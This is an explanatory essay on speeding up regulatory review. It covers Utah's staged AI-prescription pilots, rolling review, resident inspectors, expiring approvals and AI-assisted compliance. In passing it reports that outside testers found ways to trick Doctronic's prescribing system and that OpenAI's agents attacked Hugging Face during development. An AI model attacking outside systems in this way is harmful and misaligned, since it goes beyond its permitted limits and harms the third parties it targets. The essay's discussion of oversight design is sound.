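In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system write new prescriptions under a review that starts deep and becomes lighter. Nolla Health's app questions adults with mild or moderate acne, scans their faces and can prescribe from a short list of skin treatments. The table gives the stages reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

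| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. | At least 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. | At least 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. | Rest of the pilot |

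To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious side effects and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must report a severe side effect within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm, so liability still gives the company a reason to be careful.

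Patients can use the app while the state is still learning about it, so waiting for the review to finish does them little harm. However, the first two stages can reveal only fairly common problems. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no such case among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of none among the first 500. Nolla's medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That testing should help catch wrong diagnoses, but it can't show how patients will react to treatment.

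The monthly sample is also slow to catch errors. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one wrong prescription in a given month and a 96% chance over six months, which may be good enough for acne cream.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that agreement with doctors is hard to interpret. In that pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. That would miss Nolla's 95% target, but slides from the State of Utah report that the physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. A system as good as a typical doctor could therefore fail a 95% test, and a worse one could pass if it saw only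 easy cases. The 91% figure also came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

Utah has been fairly cautious with Doctronic. After seven months, physicians were still approving every renewal. The original plan allowed lighter review after 250 prescriptions overall, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medicines before it lightens review for that group. Outside testers found possible ways to trick the system, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* concludes that its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

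Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 called on the state to suspend it. An essay published by Penn LDI (2026), a health policy institute, urges caution even about refills, which it accepts are less risky than diagnosing disease. Nolla's app diagnoses disease, but only acne.

Lighter review also depends on the product staying the same. If a company replaces the underlying model in the third stage, the evidence from the first two may no longer apply. A regulator should bring back full review after any major change, so a system with frequent updates might never get past the early stages.

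### Starting earlier and staying on site

Reviewers can save time by starting before the evidence is complete. In a rolling review, the company sends in each batch of data when it is ready. The European Medicines Agency began a rolling review of Pfizer and BioNTech's covid vaccine in October 2020, while the main trial was still running. It recommended approval on 21 December, about three weeks after the formal application. Its standard review can take 210 days, not counting the time companies spend answering questions.

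Rolling review saves only the review time that overlaps with testing. Suppose the tests take 12 months and the reviewers need another six to study the results. If they can do two-thirds of that work during the tests, the product comes out after 14 months instead of 18, with the same testing and review.

The disadvantage is that reviewers sometimes waste their work. They may study a product that later fails its trial, or a part that the company then redesigns, as happened with NuScale's reactor. Reviewers of AI models could use early versions to develop tests and look for warning signs, but models change a great deal during training, so reviewers would have to repeat the most important tests on the final model.

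Another way to avoid a long review at the end is to keep inspectors on site. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the United States. They can walk around, watch the work and talk to staff, and they don't hold anything up unless they find a problem. At the NRC's hourly rate, two full-time inspectors would cost about $1.3 million a year, a small fraction of the fees for an average design certification.

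Resident inspectors notice things a company would leave out of its reports, but they can still miss a serious fault. The NRC had inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid. To find the damage, someone had to decide to look under the deposits on the lid, and managers had to be willing to shut the plant to do it. Inspectors can also grow too friendly with the people they see every day, which is a good reason to move them between sites. METR's staff at Anthropic have some of the same advantages, but no legal right to stay.

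### Approvals that expire

A regulator can approve a product for a fixed period and let the approval lapse unless the company provides better evidence. Lee and colleagues, who studied recalls of AI medical devices, suggest this for devices that reach the market with little clinical testing.

The main advantage of an approval that expires is that the company has to act to keep selling. Under accelerated approval, the FDA has to act to remove a drug that doesn't work, which took years with Makena. If Makena's approval had been due to expire, the company would have had to persuade the FDA to renew it.

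A temporary approval has to last long enough to collect the evidence. If a confirming trial takes three years, good products will lose a two-year approval along with bad ones. Regulators may also find it hard to let an approval lapse once patients depend on the product. Conditional approvals of medicines in Europe last only a year, but the authorities can renew them repeatedly. Utah sets a firmer limit on its AI pilots, which can run for 12 months with at most two one-year extensions, and the companies have no right to continue.

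An approval that expires after a year would make little difference to most frontier AI models, because developers replace their leading models within months. It would be more useful for things that last longer, such as a company's security procedures or the use of AI for a particular medical task.

All of these designs also depend on regulators noticing harm after release and acting on it. Suppose a faulty product does 10 units of harm a month, and regulators take six months to notice and another six to get it off the market. It does 120 units of harm, and halving either delay would prevent 30. The power to order a recall isn't enough, since Lee and colleagues found that 108 of 182 recalls of AI devices were still unresolved when their study ended, and 20 of these had been open for more than three years. Hosted AI models can be withdrawn faster, as the quick shutdown of Fable 5 showed.

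### Harm that can't be undone

Random checks, expiring approvals and recalls all let some dangerous products reach the public. This can be reasonable if early cases give enough warning to protect everyone else and the harm is small or repairable. Similarly, Utah's AI office is less willing to test a medical use of AI if a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has so far kept controlled substances and emergency care out of its prescribing pilots.

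Starting with a few users reduces the danger only if harm depends on the number of users. Suppose a medicine kills one patient in 1,000. Giving it to 100 people would cause 0.1 deaths on average, while giving it to 100,000 would cause 100. But if an AI model could help someone make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, a single user might be enough to start one. A small trial would then offer little protection unless the developer knew and trusted everyone in it.

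Random checks are also a poor fit. In the chemicals example, the regulator had only an 18% chance of catching any particular company. That was enough to deter a company that knew it was cutting corners, but deterrence doesn't help with a danger the company hasn't noticed. When a few developers make the most dangerous products, reviewers should examine each product in depth and use random sampling for the companies' internal tests and records.

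Rolling review and resident inspectors work better when harm would be irreversible, because reviewers can do much of their job before release. Inspectors can also watch development, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but someone still needs the power to stop the work.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should start hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers before they know which rules they need, because this work takes years. Starting early would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow AI companies down. The point about timing is persuasive, given how few reviewers the government has now.

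Winter and Bullock would also avoid heavy regulation until the need for it is clear. That is riskier, because the first clear sign of that need might be an irreversible disaster. Reviewers can't prevent it if they aren't yet allowed to act, even if they are ready.

### Can AI make review faster without making it shallower?

AI could do some of the work of review. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will be able to do many of the tasks that regulation requires of companies. An AI developer could use them to run safety tests, search its models for weaknesses, watch for incidents and write the reports the government requires. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think automation would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation.

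Some expense and delay would remain. The proposed software agents can't guard a data centre or replace the human participants that some tests need. They also can't shorten a fixed waiting period, for example if a law makes developers keep a model's weights to themselves for six months.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. One of their examples is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission, including models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated tool could identify these models for no more than $10,000 each. The tool would have to miss no more than 1% of the models the law covers and wrongly flag no more than 1% of the others.

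A tool like this would help small companies that can't afford expert testing and save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose it checks 500 models a year and five are dangerous. It would flag about ten models, half of them safe, and human experts could concentrate on those.

Proving that the tool was accurate enough would be difficult. To be 95% confident that it missed no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss, and there may not be that many. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models might arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would take effect too late. If the harm would be irreversible, using an expensive test now could be better than waiting for a cheap one that arrives after the harm is done.

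They also suggest that companies that properly use an approved compliance tool could get fewer inspections, or even protection from negligence lawsuits. Protection from lawsuits looks unwise, given evidence that medical device makers took more care after losing their compliance defence. Reducing inspections would be safer if the regulator kept some random ones.

Regulators could use AI too. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to answer companies' questions almost instantly and to analyse far more versions of a proposed rule than officials could. It could also check thousands of pages of an application for contradictions. This could greatly shorten queues and review time, but it would do less to speed up testing, which accounts for most of the wait for a new drug. The gains could be larger for AI models, because most of their tests run on computers.

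However, companies can use AI to write longer applications, which would use up some of the time regulators save by reading faster. The company's AI and the regulator's may also make the same mistakes, especially if both use the same underlying model. An investigation of OpenAI's agents found that even a single AI tool can be unreliable.

A regulator could test whether AI makes its reviews shallower by planting faults in copies of old applications. Suppose it plants 40 faults, and reviewers without AI find 28 in six months. If similar reviewers with AI find 30 in three months, the regulator has a good reason to shorten its reviews. If they find only 20, AI is making the reviews faster but less thorough. The test should include some faults that aren't on any checklist, since an AI that is excellent at spotting missing documents might still overlook a system like MCAS.
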